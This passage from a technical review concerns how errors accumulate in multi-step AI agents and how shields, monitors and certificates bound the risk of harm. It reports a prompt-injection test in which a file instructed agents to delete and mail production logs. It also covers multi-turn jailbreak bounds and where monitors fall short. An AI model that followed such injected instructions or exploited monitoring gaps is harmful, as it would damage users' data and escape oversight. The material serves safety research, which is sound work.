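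Li shows that the union bound can be tightened by subtracting the joint failure probabilities of just enough pairs to connect all the steps without forming a loop. Suppose three steps always fail together, with probability p. Two pairs connect them, so the bound becomes 3p − 2p = p, which is the true risk. Subtracting all three pairs would give 3p − 3p = 0, which is too low.

### States the agent brings about

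All these formulas use failure probabilities from runs the agent itself produces, but published figures often come from other sources. For example, Mou and colleagues measured TS-Guard's accuracy on steps from existing collections of agent runs. An agent that works under a guard and reacts to its feedback may reach quite different situations.

The best-studied version of this problem is imitation learning, in which a controller learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Suppose the learner chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. It may then make as many as T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps, according to an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that is restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

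One mistake can lead to states that the demonstrations never covered, where the learner may be wrong at every remaining step. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is at most tε. Adding this up over all T steps gives at most about T²ε/2 expected mistakes.

For example, suppose a model must repeat a symbol, either 0 or 1, and each copy is flipped with probability 0.001. In training, the model always receives the correct previous symbol, so it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. In use, it copies its own output, so a flipped symbol stays wrong until another flip corrects it, and the average rises to 4.7 mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite a formula that gives exactly this count.

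If a single mistake counts as failure, the error rate ε on the expert's states is enough to bound the chance of failure. Until its first mistake, the learner has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The chance of any mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. The quadratic growth comes from the damage after the first mistake. This argument doesn't apply to a guard tested on other agents' runs, because the states of the agent it guards may not match the test states even at the start.

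Ross and colleagues reduce the growth by training the learner on the states it reaches when it acts. In their algorithm, DAgger, the learner first trains on expert demonstrations. It then acts while the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action. The learner retrains with these examples added to its data, and the cycle repeats. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the road gets examples of steering back, which the expert's own driving seldom contains.

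If the learner errs with probability ε in the states it reaches, the extra cost over a run is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. For example, an expert can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

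### When imitation errors stay bounded

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that learning from demonstrations alone can do much better than the quadratic bound. Their argument is simplest when the expert is deterministic. If a candidate policy (a rule for choosing actions) differs from the expert somewhere in a fraction δ of complete runs, then n demonstrations reveal no difference with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, however long each run is.

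With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, we can therefore be 95% confident that every candidate that matches all the demonstrations departs from the expert in fewer than 1.7% of runs. This bound is the same whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. A later section returns to evidence from complete runs, which avoids the question of dependence between steps.

The theorem requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that the same policy apply at every step, so that a longer demonstration gives more information about it. The total reward of a run must also have a fixed range. If that range instead grows in proportion to the number of steps, so does the bound, but this is still slower than quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues obtain these results with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's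 action. Language models are trained with the same loss. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse.

Matching the expert guarantees a safe run only if the expert is safe. A million candidates is also far fewer than the functions a neural network can represent.

The argument requires the agent to match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible when it chooses from a list of tool calls but not when it sets a steering angle that can take any value. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a small error can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. An error that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

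This can happen even if the environment is stable, meaning that disturbances die out both without control and under the expert's control. In the proof, two systems look the same in the demonstrations but need different corrections. Each system's expert stabilises it but would destabilise the other system, and the learner has too little data to tell which system it faces. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, learned policies eventually strayed further than a controller that did nothing.

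The result applies to learners whose action is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state, with or without a fixed amount of added random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when the controller committed to four or eight actions at a time, a method called action chunking. More varied demonstrations also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both methods. If the environment is unstable, the worst-case error still grows exponentially for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations.

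These are worst cases, so they don't contradict the finding that the walking robot imitated equally well over longer runs. But they show that small average errors on demonstrations don't generally guarantee a safe run.

### How the steps of language agents depend on each other

Few researchers have directly measured dependence between a language agent's steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of at most 50 steps. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't increase the number of steps remaining to the goal, which ALFWorld's planner can compute.

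| Number of steps | Product of the average success rates | Runs actually free of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 13.9% | 27.4% |

The product overstated the risk of failure because errors clustered in some runs while others had none. Differences in task difficulty caused part of this clustering, so Lin and colleagues also compared repeated attempts at the same task. They still found a positive correlation between a step's success and an error-free run up to that point, but it was only 0.035 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.067). Under a stricter definition of success, which required each step to make progress, the correlation was 0.395. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear effect under the lenient definition and a correlation of 0.265 under the strict one.

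Errors can cluster because of how a model reacts to its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found in experiments that models err more often when their context already contains their earlier mistakes.

Suppose an agent's failure rate is 0.1% per step until its first error and 5% afterwards. Over 1,000 steps, 37% of runs have no errors, because the higher rate affects only runs that have already failed. But the average run contains 19 errors, or 1.9% of all steps. Anyone who used this average rate and assumed independence would predict almost no error-free runs.

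This kind of dependence makes the product underestimate the chance of a clean run. But the runs that do fail cause more damage than they would if errors were independent. Positive dependence in one benchmark also doesn't rule out negative dependence elsewhere, as with the server that rejects every thousandth call.

The ALFWorld runs also show that an agent may recover from a mistake and still fail the task. On average, Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through a run, while stating 86% confidence in that action. In 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of these runs succeeded, because recovering used up steps that the agent needed.

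Multiplying a model's stated confidences across steps is also risky. Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four school mathematics problems in a shared context, and the product of its stated confidences greatly overestimated its chance of solving all four. Overconfidence at individual steps shifted the estimate by 0.468, while dependence between steps shifted it by only 0.048.

### A million steps without an error

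Lowering the failure rate of each step can make much longer runs possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

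It did this by voting. For every move, the system queries a language model repeatedly and accepts a proposal once it is three votes ahead. Suppose each vote is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and all wrong votes name the same move. The probability of accepting the wrong move with a lead of k votes is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ).

With e = 1% and a lead of three votes, the error rate per move is about one in a million, so a run of a million moves would still contain one error on average. A lead of four reduces the rate to one in 96 million, and 99% of runs would then have no errors. Each extra vote required for the lead cuts the error rate by a factor of 99 but adds only about one query per move.

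The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every move has one correct answer, which follows from a fixed rule and the current position. Each query can therefore cover a single move, without a long history in which old mistakes pile up. The position is always known exactly, and moving a disk has no side effects. A wrong vote doesn't change the puzzle, because the system acts only after the vote.

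Voting needs errors that are largely independent. If the model picks the same wrong move 60% of the time in some position, requiring a lead of three votes raises that to 77%. In the actual run, a few moves took many more votes than the rest, which suggests that errors there were correlated. To reduce such errors, MAKER also discards responses that show signs of trouble before counting votes.

Most agent tasks lack several of these advantages. If an email contains a convincing false instruction, ten copies of the same model may all follow it. For an open-ended task, it may also be unclear whether two proposed actions count as the same vote.

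### What a 27-hour horizon implies about reliability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizons. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. Many uses of an agent require far more than 50% reliability, and modelling how failures accumulate is one way to estimate the horizon at a higher success rate.

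Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest such model. It gives an agent the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so that success decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. The horizon for success probability p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. For 99% this is 1.45% of h, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies about 23 minutes at 99% and a little over 2 minutes at 99.9%.

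*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and compared three shapes of decline for 36 combinations of model and task. A constant failure rate fitted best in 28 of them. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The failures of such an agent on long tasks can't be predicted from its good record on short ones.

METR's own data also depart from a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, a task would have to be about three times shorter for an agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it had to be four to six times shorter. In February 2026, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that failure rates probably fall as a task progresses.

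A Weibull curve can represent a failure rate that changes over time. It replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^κ, where κ = 1 means the rate is constant and κ < 1 means it falls. Published estimates of κ for the best models lie between 0.6 and 0.9. The following table applies these estimates to a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Assumed failure rate | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
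| Falling, κ = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes |
| Falling, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

With the same 50% horizon, a falling failure rate means that more of the failures occur on short tasks. The 99% horizons are extrapolations, because METR's 2025 data were too sparse to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. Plausible curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of more than 15.

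It isn't clear that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half the tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half 1 per hour. Agents then fail 36% of all tasks in the first hour, 25% of the remaining tasks in the second, and 17% of those still remaining in the third. The rate seems to fall because agents fail most of the hard tasks early, which leaves mostly easy ones, but it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that we can't rule out this explanation, or even a rate that rises within each task, from the usual curves of success against task length.

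Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed. If the rate rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed. Zhao applied this test to METR's data, and it did not clearly show a falling rate for any model. In the older of two datasets, all five leading models showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer dataset, nine of ten did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

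The test assumes, among other things, that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty. Tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, which would look like a rising failure rate. To settle this, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

These figures all measure task success, not harm. An agent that gives up has failed, usually without doing damage, while one that finishes its task may have deleted a colleague's files along the way. A 99% horizon of 23 minutes therefore doesn't mean that 1% of 23-minute runs end in harm. The rate of harm could be much lower or much higher, and it has to be measured separately.

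### Certificates composed from steps

Two papers from August 2026 combine guarantees on single steps into a guarantee on the whole sequence. Li studies a security system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Each stage uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and uses test data to make the set large enough that it misses the true label with at most a chosen probability. This guarantee holds if new cases resemble the test data.

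To keep the total risk below 10%, Li allows each stage 5% and applies the union bound. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the sets from both stages contained the true label in 92.7% of cases on average. The true risk was below the sum because the same traffic was often hard for both stages. Auditing complete cases directly gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound, while combining separate figures for each stage and their joint failures gave one only 0.6% tighter. If joint failures occur in one case in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of observing even one.

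The guarantee failed when the data changed. Li took classifiers calibrated on one dataset and ran them on real traffic from another, and their prediction sets missed the true label in every case, even where the classifier's single best guess was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator would at least have noticed. Li tested only two stages, and neither acts on the network. An agent that blocked traffic or isolated machines would change the data its next decision depends on.

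In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) study conversations in which a user tries to obtain harmful content. They define p as the lowest probability that the next turn is also safe, taken over all safe states of the conversation and all permitted attacks. Because p covers every safe state, including those the model's own answers lead to, the conversation stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ.

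This meets the condition on the agent's own states, but the bound shrinks quickly. With p = 0.95, it is 60% after 10 turns and 8% after 50. Liu and colleagues try to improve it with a second figure, β, the lowest probability that a turn is safe and keeps most of the distance to unsafe states. They state that βᵏ is a better bound when β is greater than p, but their definitions rule this out, because a turn can't be more likely to be safe and keep its distance than to be safe.

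The method also groups similar states into clusters and bounds turns within clusters separately from turns between clusters. The worked example assumes that every turn is safe with probability at least 0.9, but gives turns between clusters a probability of only 0.7. Because these assumptions contradict each other, the apparent gain in the example is not evidence that the method helps.

The theorem requires the worst case over all safe states, but Liu and colleagues estimated their figures from 100 samples per cluster, with clusters drawn from ordinary, safe conversations. An attacker may steer the conversation to states unlike any of those samples. The permitted attacks were also narrow, with at most five character edits to a reference message. Under a broader attack that gradually escalates its requests, GPT-4o stayed safe for ten turns in 62% of trials, above the reported bound of 32%.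 But the theorem doesn't cover that attack, so the 62% is only an empirical result.

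## Bounding risk from logged steps

The bound for multi-turn conversations required a worst case over every safe state, but nobody can list all the safe states of a conversation. Baheri and Wei replace an agent's transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, so the states can be listed. Four facts give only 16 states, few enough to compute which ones the agent can reach and how likely it is to reach them, using probabilities from logs of earlier runs.

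### From a transcript to a table

Baheri and Wei's main example is an agent that has to make one authorised change in a protected directory of a file system. The state records whether the agent is in that directory, whether it has write permission, whether someone has confirmed the change, and whether the agent has already made a destructive call. The language model reads the whole transcript and may use any of it to choose its next call, but the environment model includes only these four facts.

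The agent can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or stop. These six actions and 16 states give 96 state-action pairs. Each action is a type of call, so if the harm depends on an argument, such as a file path, designers must either split that type into separate actions or record the argument in the state. The shield always permits stopping.

The method rests on four assumptions:

- **Markov property.** Given the current facts and the action, the rest of the transcript says nothing more about which facts will hold next. The probabilities also stay the same throughout the run.
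- **Irreversible harm.** A run that enters an unsafe state never leaves it.
- **Safe stop.** From any state that is not yet unsafe, the agent can stop and hand over to a person without causing harm.
- **Indifferent environment.** An action has the same possible results, with the same probabilities, whichever model chose it.

The Markov property requires the state to record whether the change was confirmed. Without that record, a write in the protected directory could be the authorised change or a harmful one, depending on an earlier step that the state doesn't include.

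### A range for every probability

For each state-action pair, engineers list every result the call could have. They don't need to know how likely each one is. The list must be complete, as in any sound environment model. Including results that can't happen only loosens the bound.

The logs then show how often each result occurred. Suppose a call that sends a file can end in delivery, rejection or a leak, and 1,000 logged calls include 900 deliveries, 100 rejections and no leaks. The observed frequencies give a leak probability of zero, but a leak could still be possible even though none occurred in those 1,000 calls.

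Baheri and Wei therefore consider all probabilities close enough to the observed frequencies. They measure the distance by adding up the absolute differences over all results, and allow a distance, or radius, of at most

β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

Here n is the number of observations for the pair, k is the number of possible results, R is the number of pairs with an uncertain result, and δ is the accepted risk that the logs are misleading. With three possible results, 20 pairs, 95% confidence and 1,000 observations per pair, the logarithm is ln 2,400 ≈ 7.78 and β is about 0.125. Moving probability from one result to another changes both, so only half of β can shift, and the true probability of a leak could be as high as about 6%.

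The usual justification for such a formula assumes independent observations, but logged observations aren't independent. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) gives a counterexample in which observations are dependent because the learner sees only a simplified state. It then restores the guarantee with inequalities for dependent data. Baheri and Wei also use such an inequality.

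The number of observations can also depend on their results. An agent may give up on a tool after an early failure, so a tool with few observations may have an unusually bad record. To avoid this, Baheri and Wei fix the sample size n for each pair before looking at the logs, then use exactly the first n observations. If a pair has fewer than n, they ignore its data and allow any probabilities for the listed results, including a probability of 1 for harm.

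### The worst case over agents and probabilities

Let Wₖ(s) be an upper bound on the probability of harm within the next k calls, starting from state s. It is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 after a safe stop. For every other state, W₀(s) = 0 and

Wₖ(s) = max over a, max over q of ∑ q(s′) Wₖ₋₁(s′).

The first maximum covers every action a that the shield permits. The second covers every set of probabilities q within the radius, and the sum covers every listed next state s′. This calculation is called robust value iteration. The second maximum is easy to find because the worst q moves as much probability as the radius allows from the least risky next states to the riskiest.

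Suppose the agent in the file-sending example can send again after a delivery or a rejection. The bound is 6% for one call and 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.06, or about 12%, for two. It reaches 47% for ten calls, although the logs contain no leaks.

Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the bound holds for every controller that obeys the shield. This includes controllers that use the whole transcript, act at random or deliberately try to cause harm, because the bound is calculated by taking the most dangerous permitted action at every step. An operator can therefore replace the language model without a new certificate, as long as the environment, tools, permissions, facts and definition of harm stay the same.

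Engineers can also use the same logs to choose the shield, since the 95% confidence covers the ranges for all pairs at once. Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the bound is within the risk limit. When selecting what to forbid, it gives priority to actions that a goal-directed agent seldom needs, and it is designed to keep the goal reachable where possible. The algorithm always finds an acceptable shield because it can, if necessary, forbid everything except stopping, which causes no harm.

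This shield may forbid more than necessary. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that permits exactly the policies that are safe under the learned ranges. However, according to Baheri and Wei, that method collects its data from a simulator, while theirs works with logs of ordinary use.

### Testing the bound against known risks

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid whose true probabilities they knew. An agent has 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, each move slips with probability 0.16, and the nine cells in the middle are unsafe. Without a shield, the worst controller is almost certain to enter the unsafe cells.

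With 12,000 logged runs and a risk limit of 10%, the shield's certified risk bound was 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%, and a controller that tried to cause harm succeeded in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. Competent and random controllers had a harm rate of 0.000. The bound for the same shield fell from 18.9% with 3,000 logged runs to 2.3% with 120,000.

The 95% confidence refers to the random draw of the logs, so Baheri and Wei also repeated the procedure with 100 independent sets of 2,500 runs and 100 sets of 12,000 runs. The true risk stayed below both the certified bound and the limit every time.

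This caution leads the method to block useful actions. The first shield blocked 50.5% of the available state-action pairs. It would have blocked 25.5% if the method could have used every observation instead of a number fixed in advance.

### A hazard that never appears in the logs

The file-system test used 4,000 logged runs of a competent scripted agent that never took a harmful route. One harmful route is to get write permission in the protected directory before confirmation and then write or delete there. Another is to delete files elsewhere and then send. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and tested each with an adversarial controller over ten calls.

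| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with adversarial controller | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian ranges | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's ranges | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The shield that treated frequencies as exact permitted the hazards because its data contained no evidence of them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also reports that shields built on single estimates can violate safety. Baheri and Wei's shield blocked the harmful routes by assuming that each unobserved action would lead to its worst listed result. A competent agent completed the task in 99% of runs with any of the five shields.

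The certified risk of zero probably depends little on the observed frequencies. Even with about 4,000 observations per pair, the radius allows roughly 3% of probability to shift at each step. If a permitted action had harm among its listed results, ten calls could push the bound well above zero. The shield must therefore have blocked nearly every listed route to harm, and a worst-case shield built from the lists alone might have worked as well. The frequencies matter more on the grid, where the agent can slip into an unsafe cell.

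### Seven controllers and 1,050 runs

Next, Baheri and Wei tested language models with the same kind of shield, still built from the scripted agent's logs. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two temperatures (settings for how randomly the model chooses its words). With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, each run 150 times. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The shield blocked each forbidden call and prompted the model for another, stopping the run after four blocked calls in a row.

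None of the 1,050 shielded runs ended in an unsafe state. Without the shield, the controllers' unsafe rates ranged from 0% to 84.7%. The table shows the rates for five of the seven controllers before and after adding the shield.

| Controller | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Blocked per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% → 0% | 99.3% → 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 42.0 |
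| 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% → 0% | 3.3% → 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% → 0% | 55.3% → 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% → 0% | 59.3% → 59.3% | 6.1 |

At temperature 0, the 7B model was unsafe only when attacked, and the attack succeeded in 31 of 39 runs. The shield blocked the injected deletion in all 39. The 3B model often requested write permission before getting confirmation. When the shield refused the request, the model got confirmation and could then finish the task. The 1.5B model always began with the same forbidden request and never completed a task.

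150 runs without harm are enough alone to show with 95% confidence that a controller's unsafe rate is below 2%. Pooling all 1,050 runs gives an upper bound of 0.29% on the average rate. These figures apply to one kind of attack and one small simulated file system, which Baheri and Wei built themselves.

### How many observations a useful bound needs

The 6% shift in the file-sending example is too large for a call that can cause irreversible harm. Because the radius shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, halving it takes four times as much data. Reducing the shift to 0.1% takes about 3.9 million observations per pair, or 78 million for all 20 pairs. Even then, the bound for 50 such calls would be almost 5%.

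Each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and so the amount of data needed. Ten facts and six actions give up to 6,144 state-action pairs. Observing each of the 6,144 pairs 1,000 times takes more than six million logged calls if the calls are spread evenly. Real logs would need more, because the agent makes some calls very often and others almost never.

A different statistical method can greatly reduce these numbers. Baheri and Wei's radius uses one distance for all results, whereas *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives each transition its own interval. For this purpose, *What Are the Odds?* (2024) recommends Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of a count. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also prefers them because they are typically tighter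 than intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, the standard general-purpose bound.

The gain is largest when harm has never occurred. If a leak had a probability above 0.1%, the chance of observing none in n calls would be less than 0.999ⁿ. Splitting the 5% error allowance over 20 pairs leaves 0.25% for each, and 0.999ⁿ falls below that after about 6,000 calls. About 6,000 calls without a leak are therefore enough to support a 0.1% limit, while the general radius needs 3.9 million. This shortcut limits only the probability of the leak itself, and the recursion also needs limits on how often a call leads to a state where later harm is more likely.

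The logs must contain many uses of the action in the relevant state, whichever interval is used. If an agent has paid only 30 invoices, no formula can show that the next payment has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong.

### Predicting the risk of one particular agent

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2026) use yes-or-no facts to predict what one particular agent will do. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.

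ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one combination of facts, or state, to another. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on at the next step, so the estimated probability is 17%. These estimates form a Markov chain, a table of the chances of moving between states. ProbGuard also adds one imaginary observation to each move the designers consider valid, so that it doesn't treat every unobserved move as impossible.

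While the agent works, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, it intervenes if the probability drops to 0.86.

Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini controlling a simulated household robot.

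| Monitoring | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent early prevented most of the harm, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten. Warning the agent instead let it finish more tasks but left more unsafe runs, because it could ignore the warnings.

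Wang and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios, the monitor always gave a warning before the car broke a traffic law or crashed. The longest average warning time was 38.7 seconds, at a threshold of 0.7, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario at that threshold. A threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms, but three of the seven average warning times were under a second, including one of 0.01 seconds.

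The method can give a statistical guarantee if there are enough recorded runs, but these tests used only 30 per household task or driving scenario. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The driving figure also requires dropping the imaginary observations, so that any move missing from the records again counts as impossible. The published results show that the monitor can be useful, but its predictions don't have a statistical guarantee.

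### What changes when the model is replaced

ProbGuard's chain combines the agent's choices with the environment's responses. Suppose the current model deletes a file in 1% of visits to some state, and half of those deletions cause harm. The chain then gives a 0.5% chance of harm from that state. If a new model deletes a file in 30% of visits, the actual chance rises to 15%, but the old chain still predicts 0.5%. Operators need new recordings each time they change the model, and possibly each time they change its prompt.

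Baheri and Wei's table separates an action's effects from the model's tendency to choose it. It records that a deletion causes harm half the time, which remains true for the new model, and the shield can forbid deletion in that state. The disadvantage is that their bound assumes the most dangerous permitted choice, even if the current model rarely makes it. ProbGuard can allow a risky action to an agent that has used it carefully, and it doesn't need an action that always stops the system safely, which a car in traffic may not have.

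*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) also builds a separate chain for each combination of task and language model. It queries the model in every state that the model's choices can lead to. Most of the computing time goes into running the model, and replacing it requires repeating the whole calculation. The model chooses from the current state alone, so the method does not cover agents that use their transcripts.

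Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that when a monitor's blocking changes what the agent proposes next, runs recorded without blocking need not reveal the trade-off between safety and lost work. For example, the 3B model's 3.3% completion rate without the shield was little indication that it would complete 38.7% of tasks when the shield refused its first request. Baheri and Wei's safety bound still holds, because it covers every sequence of permitted calls, but a new test is needed to find out how much useful work the agent will do.

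### The dispute over the Markov property

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem and colleagues object that shielding requires known safety dynamics in a Markov model, an assumption they believe language agents' environments "structurally violate". They also point out that logged steps are not independent, and that success rates have to be measured again when the model is replaced.

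Baheri and Wei's method addresses several of these points by estimating the probabilities from logs, using an inequality that allows dependent observations, and covering every model that obeys the shield. The Markov property is harder to defend. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes language agents as acting on a history of observations without direct access to the environment's state. If something hidden affects the result of a call, facts taken from the transcript may not capture it.

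Suppose a reviewer misses 1% of confidential files in the morning and 5% in the afternoon. If the state doesn't record the time, the same call in the same state has different chances of causing a leak. Adding the time of day to the state as a fact solves the problem, although it creates more state-call pairs to estimate. But if the miss rate depends on how tired the reviewer is, the logs may not contain the information needed to add that fact.

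For such cases, designers can declare a tolerance η, the largest distance between the probabilities of a call's results after any two histories that lead to the same state. Baheri and Wei prove that enlarging every radius by η restores the guarantee and adds at most Tη/2 to the bound for T calls. A tolerance of 0.01 over 50 calls can therefore add up to 0.25. The reviewer's miss rate and catch rate each change by 0.04, so η is 0.08, and ten submissions can add up to 0.4.

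The logs can show that a tolerance is too small but can't prove that it is large enough. Baheri and Wei tested whether the result of a call depends on the previous state as well as the current one. They found no significant dependence in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the confirmation fact, the test detected dependence in four of seven pairs.

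But the test is too coarse to justify a useful tolerance. The largest difference it measured in the file system was 0.08, which chance could easily produce. A real departure of that size could add 0.4 to the bound over ten calls. To keep the addition below 0.01, the departure would have to be at most 0.002. The test also can't detect dependence on anything earlier than the previous state. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the comparison, no pair on the grid had enough data left.

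*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to agent runs and shows that detecting a poor fit can depend on the test used. In 15 artificial datasets, the next state depended on the previous two. Comparing the time to success with the chain's prediction revealed no problem in any of them, but comparing the chain with one that uses the previous two states revealed the dependence in all 15. The paper tests its method on controlled data and leaves raw runs from real agent benchmarks to future work.

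Some evidence suggests that a short state can replace much of a transcript. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) trained programs to condense the history in two simulated environments. The agents often performed about as well with far less text, although how much could be cut varied by type of task. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines that help predict an agent's next step and its failures. But a summary that preserves average performance may still omit a fact that makes a rare call dangerous.

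Bensalem and colleagues also propose tolerances, so that a guarantee weakens in proportion to how far its assumptions fail instead of becoming void. They say this requires a way to measure the distance between behaviours, which nobody has for the meaning of text. Baheri and Wei avoid that difficulty by measuring distances between probabilities over a finite list of states, but they have no way to establish the largest distance over all the histories an agent could produce.

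If no sequence of permitted calls and listed results leads to harm, the bound is zero regardless of the tolerance, the probabilities, or how they depend on history, as in an ordinary invariant proof. For irreversible harm, designing tools and permissions to remove every listed route is therefore safer than estimating a small probability for one that remains. The dispute over the Markov assumption matters most when the task requires a call that can sometimes go wrong, such as sending a file after a fallible reviewer has checked it.

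Even a bound of zero holds only if the lists are complete and the facts are correct. Software can reliably record whether it executed a deletion, but it needs a fallible detector to decide whether a file contains personal data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the chance that an agent breaks a rule when such detectors make errors, however the errors are correlated. Their method needs a failure probability for each detector, which is hard to measure when an attacker may have written the text the detector reads.

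## Testing complete runs

A tester can bound the risk of harm by running the agent from start to finish many times and counting the runs in which harm occurs. This method doesn't need a model of the environment or a probability for each step. Each run gives one yes-or-no result, so it doesn't matter how the steps within a run depend on each other. The drawback is that the number of runs needed grows tenfold whenever the acceptable risk shrinks tenfold.

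### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose each run causes harm with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject every value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

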